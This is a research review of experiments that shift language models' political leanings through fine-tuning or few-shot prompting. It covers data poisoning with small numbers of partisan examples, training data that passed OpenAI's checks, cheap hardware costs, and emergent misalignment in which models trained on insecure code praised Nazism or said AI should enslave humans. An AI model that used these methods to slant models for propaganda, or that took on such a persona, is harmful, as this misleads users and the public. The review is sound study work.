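Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on smaller sets of answers about gender and tested it on the economy, race and immigration. With 100 left-leaning answers, the scores on the economy and race approached −1, the end of the scale, so using 500 answers changed them little. With 100 right-leaning answers, the model moved well to the right on both topics. Larger sets moved it further, but each addition had less effect.

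Immigration was the exception. A hundred left-leaning answers moved the score from about zero to about −0.7, but a hundred right-leaning ones barely changed it, and the full set only raised it to +0.22. The researchers describe the model's neutral stance as more resistant, but "neutral" is misleading because 50% of its answers on immigration leaned left before training and 48% leaned right, which cancelled out to a score near zero.

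A hundred examples are enough for some combinations of topic and direction but too few for others. Chen and colleagues didn't try 100 examples spread across all six topics. A mixed set like that is closer to what a propagandist would write, and it might well work better.

Partisan examples may also end up in a larger body of ordinary training data, through carelessness or sabotage. To test this, the researchers mixed 1,000 partisan answers about gender with 10,000 or 52,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions. Even in the larger mixture, where about one example in 50 was partisan, the model shifted substantially. Training on Alpaca alone moved it to the left, so a general side effect of fine-tuning can't explain the shifts to the right. Adding neutral data therefore didn't cancel the effect of 1,000 partisan answers, but it remains unclear whether 20 partisan answers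 among 1,000 examples would have any effect.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, came closer to testing that. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models and four of OpenAI's closed ones on sets of 5,000 examples, in which they had hidden 25 to 100 answers hostile to Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News personality. OpenAI's checks blocked GPT-4o mini after the training but let the other three through, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the highest possible bias score. The test questions were new but all about Biden. A model can evidently learn an attitude to one politician from 100 examples or fewer, but Bowen and colleagues did not test whether the attitude spreads to taxes or immigration.

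### Writing the examples with an open-weight model

Chen and colleagues published their questions but withheld the partisan answers to prevent misuse. Withholding them achieves little if anyone can generate similar answers, as Agiza, Mostagir and Reda did without a closed model in *PoliTune* (2024). They collected posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. They used Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model, to discard posts that were irrelevant or off-message. For each remaining post, the model wrote an instruction that the post could answer, one answer that fitted the ideology and one that contradicted it. The researchers could then use these pairs of answers for direct preference optimisation.

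The researchers built 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples from the posts, plus 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning preference examples. They used LoRA to train Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on a single A40, a data-centre card with 48 gigabytes of memory. During training, GPT-4 graded the models' replies from 0 (strongly left) through 10 (neutral) to 20 (strongly right). Llama-3-8B's scores rose close to 20 when it was trained on right-leaning data, and left-leaning preference data moved scores the other way.

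The grading used only four distinct questions, because one of the five listed prompts appears twice. The repeated prompt asks the model for its own ideology, and the other three ask about the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. A model could learn to answer these four and still give noncommittal answers about rent control. Agiza and colleagues also gave the models the Political Compass test, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, and their scores also moved in the intended direction.

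Their sample answers suggest that the quality of the writing matters more than the amount. Models trained on the larger, post-based sets replied in the clipped style of social media. One model meant to be left-leaning introduced itself as a libertarian and broke off with "can't afford it." After training on the much smaller preference sets, Llama-3-8B gave long, organised arguments. Because the researchers changed both the text and the training method, it is impossible to tell which change made the difference. Either way, a propagandist doesn't need a large archive of partisan writing, or an account with a company that might notice how it is being used.

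### Sixteen and thirty-three examples

The smallest training sets come from *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* by Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, on 16 question-and-answer pairs to make a left-leaning version and on 33 to make a right-leaning one. They based the pairs on a 12-item psychological scale of social and economic conservatism, which covers topics such as abortion, welfare benefits and patriotism.

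The researchers then asked for the models' views on 105 political statements, repeating each statement 105 times. Another model sorted the free-form replies into four grades of agreement or "prefer not to answer". The original Llama declined to take a position in 55.0% of cases. After fine-tuning on a few dozen examples, the left-leaning version declined in 3.5% and the right-leaning version in 12.6%.

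The experiment is weaker evidence of a broad ideology because Wachter and colleagues drew the test statements largely from the same scale as the training examples, so the test covered subjects on which they had trained the model. They also used the fine-tuned models to calibrate the left-right scale on which they placed those models. The original Llama falls between the two fine-tuned versions on that scale, which confirms the direction of the change but doesn't measure it against anything external. They also trained an unusually large number of parameters for LoRA, 285 million or about 27% of the model, mostly because they retrained the whole layer that turns the model's internal state into words.

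The experiments used different measures, so the last column of this table can't serve as a ranking:

| Source | Model | Partisan examples | Hardware or cost | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | GPT-3 Davinci (closed) | 5,282, from at most 843 originals | Under $300 | Right of centre on tests outside the training data |
| *The Political Preferences of LLMs* | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 31,848 right, 34,434 left | About $2,000 in total | Intended direction on four tests |
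| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | About 1,000 on gender, right-leaning | Two A100s | Score on the economy from −0.66 to +0.59 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (closed) | About 1,000 on gender, right-leaning | OpenAI's service | Score on the economy from −0.78 to +0.75 |
| Bowen and colleagues | 24 open-weight models, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | 25 to 100 among 5,000 | Up to four A6000s for 3 to 9 hours | More hostile to Biden, usually more so in larger models |
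| Agiza and colleagues | Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B | 2,300 to 11,000 | One A40 | Right-trained Llama close to 20 out of 20 |
| Wachter and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 16 left, 33 right | About 40 GPU-hours for the whole study | Declined answers from 55% to 3.5% (left) and 12.6% (right) |

Computing was a minor expense in all of these experiments. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on about 600,000 tokens, assuming 200 per example and counting three passes. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about three and a half minutes on one A100 at 40% utilisation. The $300 Rozado spent was at OpenAI's prices and included his trial runs.

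### Doubts about the measurements

The IdeoINST scores don't measure how the models answer an ordinary user. According to the appendix, the researchers put an instruction before each question that asked for "a distinct political ideology" and a clear position. The model could choose left, right or neutral, but the wording encouraged it to take a side, which probably explains why Llama-2-7B was almost never neutral on the economy. Wachter and colleagues allowed refusals, and found that unaltered ChatGPT declined to take a position 93% of the time. Chen and colleagues' result is better described as a change in which side the model takes when asked to take one. That is enough for a propagandist who writes the prompts, but it is weaker evidence that fine-tuning changed how the model answers by default.

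GPT-4 wrote most of the questions and all the answers, then graded the results. The fine-tuned models might have picked up phrases that GPT-4 associates with one side, in which case its grades would have reflected style instead of content. To check, Chen and colleagues had three people label a sample of 180 answers. Their agreement with GPT-4 was between 0.70 and 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good agreement, though the human and GPT-4 labels often differed on what counts as neutral.

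The researchers also put the 62 statements of the Political Compass test to the fine-tuned models and had Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet judge the replies. After right-leaning training, GPT-3.5 still moved right by 0.63 to 0.89, depending on the training topic. Llama-2-7B moved right by only 0.03 to 0.34, though it still moved left by 0.52 to 0.71 after left-leaning training. The case that 1,000 right-leaning examples give a small open-weight model a right-wing outlook therefore looks much weaker on this test, which uses human-written questions and a different judge. However, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) calls the test a less than ideal measure of political leaning, and Wachter and colleagues cite evidence that models answer differently when they have to pick from its four options.

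All these experiments also concern American politics, mostly reduced to left and right. Paschalides and colleagues trained models towards five positions, but on the same American spectrum. Models are trained on enormous amounts of American partisan argument before fine-tuning, so a few hundred examples may only have to make them favour one side of what they have already learned. Their training data includes much less from, say, Sri Lankan Marxists, and developers usually train chat models to refuse violent extremist material, so 100 examples may not be enough in those cases.

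Chen and colleagues and Agiza and colleagues also did not compare fine-tuning with prompting, the comparison that matters most for misuse. *Political Plasticity* (2026) reports that few-shot prompting with one to nine examples shifts models' political answers, and that more examples produce larger shifts. Two GPT-5 models moved substantially on both axes tested, while most of the others moved mainly on economic freedom. Nine examples in a prompt might therefore produce much of the shift that 100 training examples do.

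Finally, the main text of Chen and colleagues' paper reports no test of arithmetic, reasoning or any other skill unrelated to politics, so their models may have lost some general capability during fine-tuning. Agiza and colleagues judged quality by comparing sample answers. Wachter and colleagues argued that such a small training set should leave a model's language and reasoning intact, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

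### Larger and newer models

Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 were already old when Chen and colleagues published, and are very old now. The results would mostly be of historical interest if newer and larger models resisted partisan training. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are easier to manipulate, but their evidence is thin. They compared four models, had to assume that GPT-3.5 was the largest, and found that Llama-2-13B shifted less than Llama-2-7B. They attributed this to the larger Llama's stronger initial left-wing bias. That may be right, but the claim then depends mainly on GPT-3.5, which differs from the Llamas in much more than size.

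Bowen and colleagues had better evidence, because they compared models of different sizes within eight families. After five passes through the data, larger models learned significantly more bias against Biden (p = 0.022), though after one pass the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.40). The effect is modest. A model ten times larger scores about 0.09 higher, if the regression uses natural logarithms and the bias score runs from 0 to 1, as such scores usually do. In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger models learned less bias, perhaps because the smallest version was unusually easy to influence. Excluding that family made the link between size and bias significant after every pass.

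Prompting shows a similar pattern. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven open-weight models with 200,000 invented personas and found broader and more polarised shifts in the larger models. Both results may occur because larger models need fewer examples to learn almost anything, including politics.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found ideological generalisation in GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model newer than GPT-3.5. They reported that the training preserved the model's general capabilities. Their training examples were far less openly partisan than the answers in IdeoINST.

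## Fine-tuning on innocuous economics and music answers

Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers that mention no party, politician or culture-war topic. They wrote 200 technical questions, such as what determines the optimal tax base, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. The right-leaning answer to the tax question favours taxing consumption, on the grounds that taxes on capital discourage investment and encourage firms to shift their profits. The left-leaning answer treats taxes on capital income and wealth as essential to a progressive tax system, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness and administrative cost. All three read like a dry textbook, and an economist could defend any of them.

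Each set of answers produced a separate model: Econ-Right, Econ-Left or Econ-Balanced. The researchers made Music-Right and Music-Left in the same way from 100 casual questions about music. When the question is whether country or hip-hop is better, the right-leaning answer is country, because its stories feel real, and the left-leaning answer is hip-hop, because it is inventive. The Music-Right training set has under 4,000 words. Other sets imitate material a business might use, with 62 answers about company finance, 50 about workplace policy and 50 that promote food supplements. The last group of 100 questions, about food safety, has scientific answers, pseudoscientific answers, and factual answers in the style of a wellness magazine.

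Every dataset passed OpenAI's check of customers' training data. People who train open-weight models face no such check, but the experiment is still relevant to them because it compares fine-tuning with prompting and measures general capability.

### Breadth: shifts on ten other subjects

Graham and colleagues call the reach of the effect its breadth. They asked each model questions in ten categories outside its training data, including criminal justice, health and cultural taste. An LLM judge, the original GPT-4.1, scored every answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a question p in category k, the ideological shift is

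Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model),

where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers. Averaging Δₖ(p) over the questions in a category gives the shift for that category, and a model has generalised to the category if the average differs significantly from zero. Negative numbers mean a move to the right, the opposite of the IdeoINST scores.

Econ-Right shifted by −0.186 on average and Econ-Left by +0.168. In an appendix that averages five answers per question, both shifts are about 0.20 in size and significant in all ten categories. Econ-Right moved most on criminal justice (−0.32) and least on cultural taste (−0.13). The original model averaged about 0.58, a little left of the midpoint. Although the two shifts were about equal, Econ-Left therefore ended more than twice as far from neutral (near 0.75) as Econ-Right (near 0.4).

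The effect reached everyday questions too. Econ-Right moved by −0.18 on consumer preferences but by only −0.05 on leisure. On control questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, Econ-Right moved by −0.02 and Econ-Left by +0.05, so a general side effect of fine-tuning explains little of the shift. Answering like an economist explains somewhat more, because Econ-Balanced also moved right, by 0.05, about a quarter as far as Econ-Right.

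The business sets had nearly as much effect. The finance answers shifted the model by −0.135 or +0.131, depending on their slant. The workplace-policy answers shifted it by +0.152, which is 90% of Econ-Left's shift, with a quarter as many examples. Calling the workplace set "innocuous" is generous, however. One answer warns that making everyone return to the office burdens carers and disabled employees, and another treats differences in how often men and women quit as an urgent systemic problem. Many human resources departments would publish such advice, but most American readers could guess the writer's politics. The music results are more surprising. Averaged over the same ten categories, Music-Right moved by −0.22 and Music-Left by +0.15.

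When asked to choose between physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, Econ-Left chose "left" more often than the original model, and Econ-Right chose "starboard" more often. Neither changed its preference between east and west. This suggests that part of the effect comes from the words themselves. Graham and colleagues suspect a shallow association between their political and literal meanings.

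Claude wrote all of these training answers, so they may signal an ideology more consistently than human writing does. To check, the researchers fine-tuned on human-written questions and answers from think tank websites. The 147 from three right-leaning think tanks, including the Heritage Foundation, produced a shift of −0.07, and the 92 from two left-leaning ones produced a shift of +0.11. These shifts were smaller than those from Claude's answers, even though the human text was openly political.

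### Other judges, forced choices and human questionnaires

Using GPT-4.1 to judge GPT-4.1's answers is an obvious weakness, so the researchers also had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score them. The shifts under each new judge correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the original ones, and where the original judge had found a significant shift, the others agreed on its direction at least 97% of the time. The judges agreed less about the size of the shifts. GPT-4o put the two economics models at −0.14 and +0.24, while Claude put them at −0.21 and +0.15, so whether the left or the right version moved further depends on the judge.

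All four judges followed the same instructions, which included looking for implicit signals such as individual or collective framing. An answer about education that mentions incentives can therefore count as right-leaning even if it recommends no right-wing policy. A forced choice avoids this problem. The researchers wrote 159 questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning option, and counted how often each model picked the left-leaning one. The original model did so 70% of the time, Econ-Left 86%, Econ-Balanced 59% and Econ-Right 42%.

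Those figures average over both orders of the options, and the order strongly affected Econ-Right's answers. It picked the left-leaning option 62% of the time when that option came first and 23% when it came second. Reversing the order changed its majority choice on 40% of the questions, compared with 4% for Econ-Left. Econ-Right did shift to the right on average, but on many questions an option's position influenced its choice more than the option's politics did.

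The researchers also used OpinionsQA, which contains 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. For each question, they compared the model's probabilities for the options with the answers of American Democrats and Republicans. The score is the model's similarity to Democrats minus its similarity to Republicans. It was +0.05 for the original model, +0.01 for Econ-Right and +0.07 for Econ-Left. These changes are small partly because the score cannot exceed the distance between the two parties' own answers, and Democrats and Republicans agree on many survey questions. Econ-Right also became more similar to Republicans without becoming less similar to Democrats, so by this measure it moved closer to the public as a whole. Music-Right scored −0.06, meaning it was more similar to Republicans than to Democrats.

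The economics result looks weaker still on two questionnaires written by people. The Political Compass test put the original model at −8.4 on its economic axis, where negative is left. Econ-Right moved to −4.0, but Econ-Balanced moved slightly further, to −3.5. The Wahl-O-Mat, a German government tool that matches voters to parties, gave nearly identical results for the two models on most parties, and both still matched the Greens most closely. On these tests, training on right-leaning economics shifted the model no more than training on textbook economics. A chattier rewrite of the same right-leaning answers had a larger effect and moved the model closest to the pro-market Free Democrats, although it had produced a smaller shift in open-ended answers.

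The Music-Right result stands out, and a judge that mistakes style for politics can't explain it. The model's agreement with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag, rose to 89%, from 24% for the original model, and it landed in the right-wing authoritarian quadrant of the Political Compass. It was trained on English answers about American musical taste that said nothing about policy, but tested with German questions about German policy.

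### Extreme answers to leading questions

When asked for its view of Black people, Econ-Right replied that remaining disparities mostly reflect skills and preferences, not discrimination. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, Econ-Left argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or the threat of it. To measure how common such answers are, Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts meant to draw out hard-right views and 85 for hard-left views. The GPT-4.1 judge scored the answers for extremity from 0 to 1. The table shows these scores alongside the models' accuracy on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test.

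| Model | Training examples | Extremity, right-wing prompts | Extremity, left-wing prompts | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | none | 0.09 | 0.11 | 94.6% |
| Econ-Right | 200 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 94.1% |
| Econ-Balanced | 200 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 94.8% |
| Econ-Left | 200 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 94.5% |
| Music-Right | 100 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 95.5% |
| Music-Left | 100 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 93.6% |
| Workplace policy | 50 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 94.9% |
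| Food safety, scientific | 100 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 94.2% |
| Food safety, pseudoscientific | 100 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 78.4% |

The scores overstate how often the models endorsed anything extreme. The judge gave the lowest scores to answers that actively argued against the premise, and scored neutral, evasive or unexplained refusals at 0.4 to 0.6. A model that stopped arguing against the premise would therefore score as more extreme, even if it endorsed nothing extreme. This may be why Econ-Balanced matched Econ-Right on the right-wing prompts, and why Econ-Right scored higher on the left-wing prompts than on the right-wing ones. In a re-run of the right-wing set with five answers per prompt, the original model scored 0.14, Econ-Balanced 0.29 and Econ-Right 0.40, so fine-tuning on balanced economics answers was enough to produce more than half of Econ-Right's increase.

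The ideological effect is much clearer for Music-Right and the workplace model, because each became far more extreme on its own side than on the other. For the think-tank models, the share of answers scoring 0.7 or more, a level that a bare refusal shouldn't reach, rose from 0.4% to 24.7% after training on the right-leaning websites and to 5.1% after training on the left-leaning ones.

Most of these prompts are leading, and they concern race science, antisemitism, communist atrocities and similar subjects. The results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see such answers. They are more relevant to someone who wants extremist text from a model that normally refuses to write it, although removing the refusals directly would be more reliable.

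### Fine-tuning against five examples in a prompt

Graham and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning adds to few-shot prompting, which they call amplification:

amplification = shift after fine-tuning − shift after few-shot prompting.

For the few-shot version, they gave the original GPT-4.1 five questions and answers drawn at random from the training set, and told it to keep to the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five different draws. The table shows the results for new economics questions and the averages over the ten unrelated categories.

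| Training set and test questions | Few-shot prompting | Fine-tuning | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning, economics | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.05 |
| Right-leaning, other categories | −0.01 | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning, economics | +0.17 | +0.24 | +0.07 |
| Left-leaning, other categories | +0.15 | +0.19 | +0.04 |

On economics, five examples produced most of the effect of fine-tuning, whether they leaned left or right. On other subjects, five left-leaning examples produced more than three-quarters of the effect, and the remaining difference could be due to chance in three of the ten categories. Five right-leaning examples had almost no effect outside economics, and on criminal justice they moved the model slightly left. On these other subjects, fine-tuning therefore added a great deal when the aim was to move GPT-4.1 right, but little when the aim was to move it left, the way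 it already leaned.

The paper compares 5 examples in a prompt with 200 in training. Some of the amplification from fine-tuning may come from the extra 195 examples, since *Political Plasticity* found that political shifts grow with the number of examples. All 200 would take up about 46,000 tokens, which GPT-4.1 can easily accept in one prompt. The paper's summary, that prompting shows the direction of the shift and fine-tuning goes further, fits the data for five examples but may not hold for a prompt containing all 200.

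A propagandist would also be more likely to write an instruction than to paste in economics questions. The researchers instructed the original model to be an economist who emphasises market efficiency. It adopted the tone, but its politics shifted less, and less coherently, than with examples. They do not report instructing it to answer as a hard-line conservative, which would have been a harder test for fine-tuning. Another of their comparisons suggests that such an instruction might have had a larger effect than fine-tuning. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on a published dataset that trains it to claim it is conscious, expressed a set of related attitudes 31.5% of the time. The rate was 27.4% with ten examples in a prompt, and 82.3% when the model was told to pretend to be conscious.

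Fine-tuning's clearest advantage was that it produced the most extreme answers more often than any of the few-shot versions did. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which examples in a prompt do not override. The advantage would shrink for an uncensored model, which has little safety training left.

### Arithmetic and neutral data

All but one of the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models scored within one percentage point of the original's 94.6% on GSM8K. The standard error at that accuracy is about 0.6 points, so these differences are probably noise. The exception was the model trained on pseudoscientific food advice, which lost 16.2 points. Graham and colleagues suggest that a severe ideological shift and a loss of capability go together. But the food advice was also the only training set that was false by design, and Music-Right, which had a similar extremity score on the right-wing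 prompts, lost no accuracy. The loss may come from training on false statements, regardless of their ideology.

This is much better evidence on general capability than earlier experiments offered, but it covers only one skill, school arithmetic. A model could keep its arithmetic score and still become worse at summarising a report fairly or following long instructions. The scores also come from GPT-4.1, and fine-tuning may harm a smaller open-weight model's abilities more.

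Mixing the 200 economics answers with 200 ordinary ones about programming and household tasks weakened the shifts. Econ-Left's average shift shrank by half, to +0.10, but remained significant in all ten categories. Econ-Right's shrank to −0.02 and remained significant in only two. The researchers think the mixture weakened Econ-Right's shift more because its training opposed GPT-4.1's own leftward lean. Chen and colleagues' openly partisan answers had still shifted models when mixed with far larger amounts of neutral text. The effect of a subtle slant seems easier to dilute, at least when the slant opposes the model's starting position.

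### The weaker result on an open-weight model

Google's Gemma-3 12B was the only open-weight model in the study. Graham and colleagues trained it with LoRA on the same files. Econ-Right shifted it by −0.04, about a fifth of the shift in GPT-4.1, and Econ-Left by +0.09, about half. Both shifts are statistically significant, but Econ-Balanced moved the model by −0.06, further right than Econ-Right did, so on this measure the right-leaning content added nothing to the effect of ordinary economics.

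The differences were larger on forced-choice questions. The original Gemma picked the left-leaning option 39% of the time, Econ-Balanced 32%, Econ-Right 21% and Music-Right 12%. The right-leaning option appears to have been listed first every time in these runs. In GPT-4.1, that order exaggerated most of the rightward shifts by a quarter or more, but Music-Right's shift is too large to be explained by order alone.

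The training may have been too light. Gemma's shifts grew when the researchers used a larger add-on or trained for longer, so a determined user could probably produce larger shifts with the same data. Gemma may also have been too small, since Bowen and colleagues found that larger models usually learned more bias from a few examples. If so, the flagship open-weight models of 2026 might respond more like GPT-4.1, but the study did not test any of them. Trying more settings on Gemma would have cost little. All sixteen of its training runs took about 1.3 hours in total on one H100, which costs less than $4 at $2.74 an hour.

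### Emergent misalignment

Graham and colleagues' explanation is that the model infers what kind of person would give the training answers, then answers other questions as that person would. The idea comes largely from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, without any comment on the flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also sometimes answered harmless questions by recommending crimes, praising Nazi ideology or asserting that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did. The rate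 was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

The most informative part of the experiment is a control in which the researchers trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the content of the code can't have caused the difference. Betley and colleagues proposed that the cause is the intent implied by the answers. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious, but supplying one on request is helpful.

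Emergent misalignment differs from the removal of safeguards. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to accept such requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour. It also differs from ideological generalisation because its training data was itself harmful. Graham and colleagues showed that a similar spread can come from answers that few people would call harmful.

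### The persona explanation

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to imitate many kinds of author and character while learning to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. On this view, rewarding answer y to question x should make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

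One can write this as a mixture over characters z:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z) · P(y | x, z).

Training could change how each character answers, P(y | x, z), or the weight each character receives, P(z). If it mostly changes the weights, training on one subject will affect answers on every other subject. This would also explain why weak hints are enough. Suppose a conservative is 10% more likely than a progressive to write each of 100 answers praising country music. A reader who treated the answers as independent evidence would multiply the odds that the author is conservative by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, and the answers are not independent, but the arithmetic shows how a hundred trivial preferences could identify a political type.

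*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by some of the same researchers as the insecure-code study, gives an example with no harmful content. After training on archaic bird names, a model behaved as though it lived in the 19th century. Marks and colleagues cite its statement that the United States has 38 states. Bird names have no logical connection to the number of states, but a writer who used the archaic names might well have also written that there were 38 states.

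Researchers have also looked for personas inside models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice. They broke the activity down into about two million features and found that one, which they named the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination.

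Nadaf (2026) tests this more directly in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B process identical passages under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. The difference in internal activity gave a small set of directions that represent who is speaking. When Nadaf removed these directions throughout training on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the speaker directions to the model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so this may have blocked the training as a whole. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the control that inspired the theory. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2%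 of the time, and the same code presented as teaching material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

All of that evidence concerns malicious or reckless personas. For political personas, Graham and colleagues rely on reading their models' answers. Econ-Right took up race science when the question sounded academic but resisted conspiracy theories, which suits a contrarian professor better than a generic right-winger. A model trained on a music snob's praise of the classics sounded conservative on transgender people and immigration but moved slightly left on the environment. Tone alone can also matter. Training a food-safety model on factually correct answers in a wellness magazine's voice cut its score for challenging dangerous health beliefs from 0.74 to 0.58. These patterns fit the persona explanation, but the researchers chose the examples after seeing the results, and they say the cause is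 still an open question. They suggest testing the explanation with Anthropic's *persona vectors* method, which identifies patterns of internal activity that control character traits.

A model's politics might shift without the model representing a persona, or particular kind of author. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that about 4% of the neurons in four small Llama and Qwen models respond to politics in general, while under 1% are specific to a topic. Training on economics could alter these general neurons and so change the answers on abortion. Even for emergent misalignment, which researchers have studied far more, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the reason for the broad spread contested.

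A simple political prediction based on the persona explanation has also failed. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 answers naming favourite sports teams, either from the American South or from coastal states. Terry expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Instead, both models' answers changed in much the same way, with no consistent partisan direction. Both supported gun rights and abortion more than the original model did. Their explanations were often incoherent, so part of the change may be noise, or a result of training a model that normally denies having opinions to state them. A favourite team may also be too weak a clue to a fan's politics. But Terry's training set was as large as the one used for Music-Right, and nobody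 could have confidently predicted that training on country music would make a model agree with the AfD while training on southern sports teams would not make one conservative.

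## How firmly a trained-in view holds

An average shift doesn't show whether a model would give the same answer if someone reworded the question or argued back. Econ-Right moved to the right on average, but its choices often depended on which option came first. Such a model may have acquired an outlook, or only a new way of answering certain kinds of questions. This is hard to tell because ordinary models' political answers are already unstable.

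### Questionnaires and their wording

The Political Compass test has no neutral option among its four answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow*, reviewed twelve studies that had given the test to language models and found that ten had used prompts meant to make the models choose an answer. They then gave the test to ten models without such prompts. Four of the models never chose an option, and even the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, did so only 75.8% of the time. In 95% of the answers they examined that chose no option, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63% it argued both sides. Such a model takes no side by default, so forcing it to choose shows only which side it takes under pressure.

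Small changes in wording mattered too. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" each statement, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0 on a scale from −10 to 10. Across ten such rewordings, both Mistral and GPT-3.5 moved further than the distance the test's makers put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Training on 200 right-leaning economics answers moved GPT-4.1 by 4.4 points on the same axis, so changing one phrase had more than half the effect of that training, although in an older and weaker model.

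Röttger and colleagues also asked the two models to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice version to disagreeing in free text on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. The format probably causes this one-way pattern, by inclining models to agree when they pick from a list or to object when they write an essay. The researchers recommend testing models in the way people will use them, varying the wording, and limiting claims to the setting tested. For propaganda, that means prioritizing articles and replies to critics over questionnaires.

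Later studies found the same instability in newer models. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models and found that replacing one side's vocabulary with the other's moved their stance by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and building a partisan premise into the question moved it by 1.14. When a user's biography mentioned being liberal, every model with enough data moved in the liberal direction. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), models reversed their stance when the prompt contained an argument against it. Models differ a good deal in how easily they shift. When *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tried four alternatives to a direct question, Mistral changed its stance on 19 of 24 issues, while Grok-3-mini was the steadiest.

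A model's answers also vary with the language of the question. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) compared seven models in 14 languages and found them most left-libertarian in English. Asking a model to name its own position does not avoid these problems. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models place themselves in the centre, but their answers to individual statements are left-libertarian. This weakens the PoliTune results somewhat, because one of the four questions used in that grading asked the model for its own ideology.

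*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* defends the Political Compass as a consistent basis for large comparisons, and cites earlier evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. This reasonably justifies before-and-after comparisons with identical wording. A questionnaire can show that training moved a model, but running it once gives almost no evidence of how easily the model would move back.

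### Five ideologies and three kinds of test

Paschalides and colleagues went beyond questionnaires by collecting 250,760 statements by 447 American politicians, whom they sorted into five positions: Progressive-Left, Left-Wing, Center, Right-Wing and Conservative-Right. GPT-4o turned the statements into first-person answers and wrote a question for each, which left between 2,093 and 6,843 pairs per position. The models also learned to fill gaps in party manifestos, rank five statements by agreement, and identify the subject of a bill in Congress. Training had two stages, first towards a broad political side and then towards the exact position.

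The researchers compared base models prompted with the ideology's name, fine-tuned models given no such label, and fine-tuned models given the label. Fine-tuning clearly had the larger effect on questionnaire answers. The Progressive-Left and Center models stood 2.44 points apart on the Political Compass's economic axis with prompting alone, and 7.38 points apart with fine-tuning. But the gap between Right-Wing and Conservative-Right was still small enough to be chance (p = 0.17), as was the gap between Left-Wing and Progressive-Left. The models had learned a side, but there is only weak evidence that they had learned a precise position within it.

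The ranking test is harder to interpret. In the main text, the Progressive-Left and Left-Wing versions of Llama-3 agree slightly more after fine-tuning, but in the appendix their correlation falls from 0.77 to 0.51.

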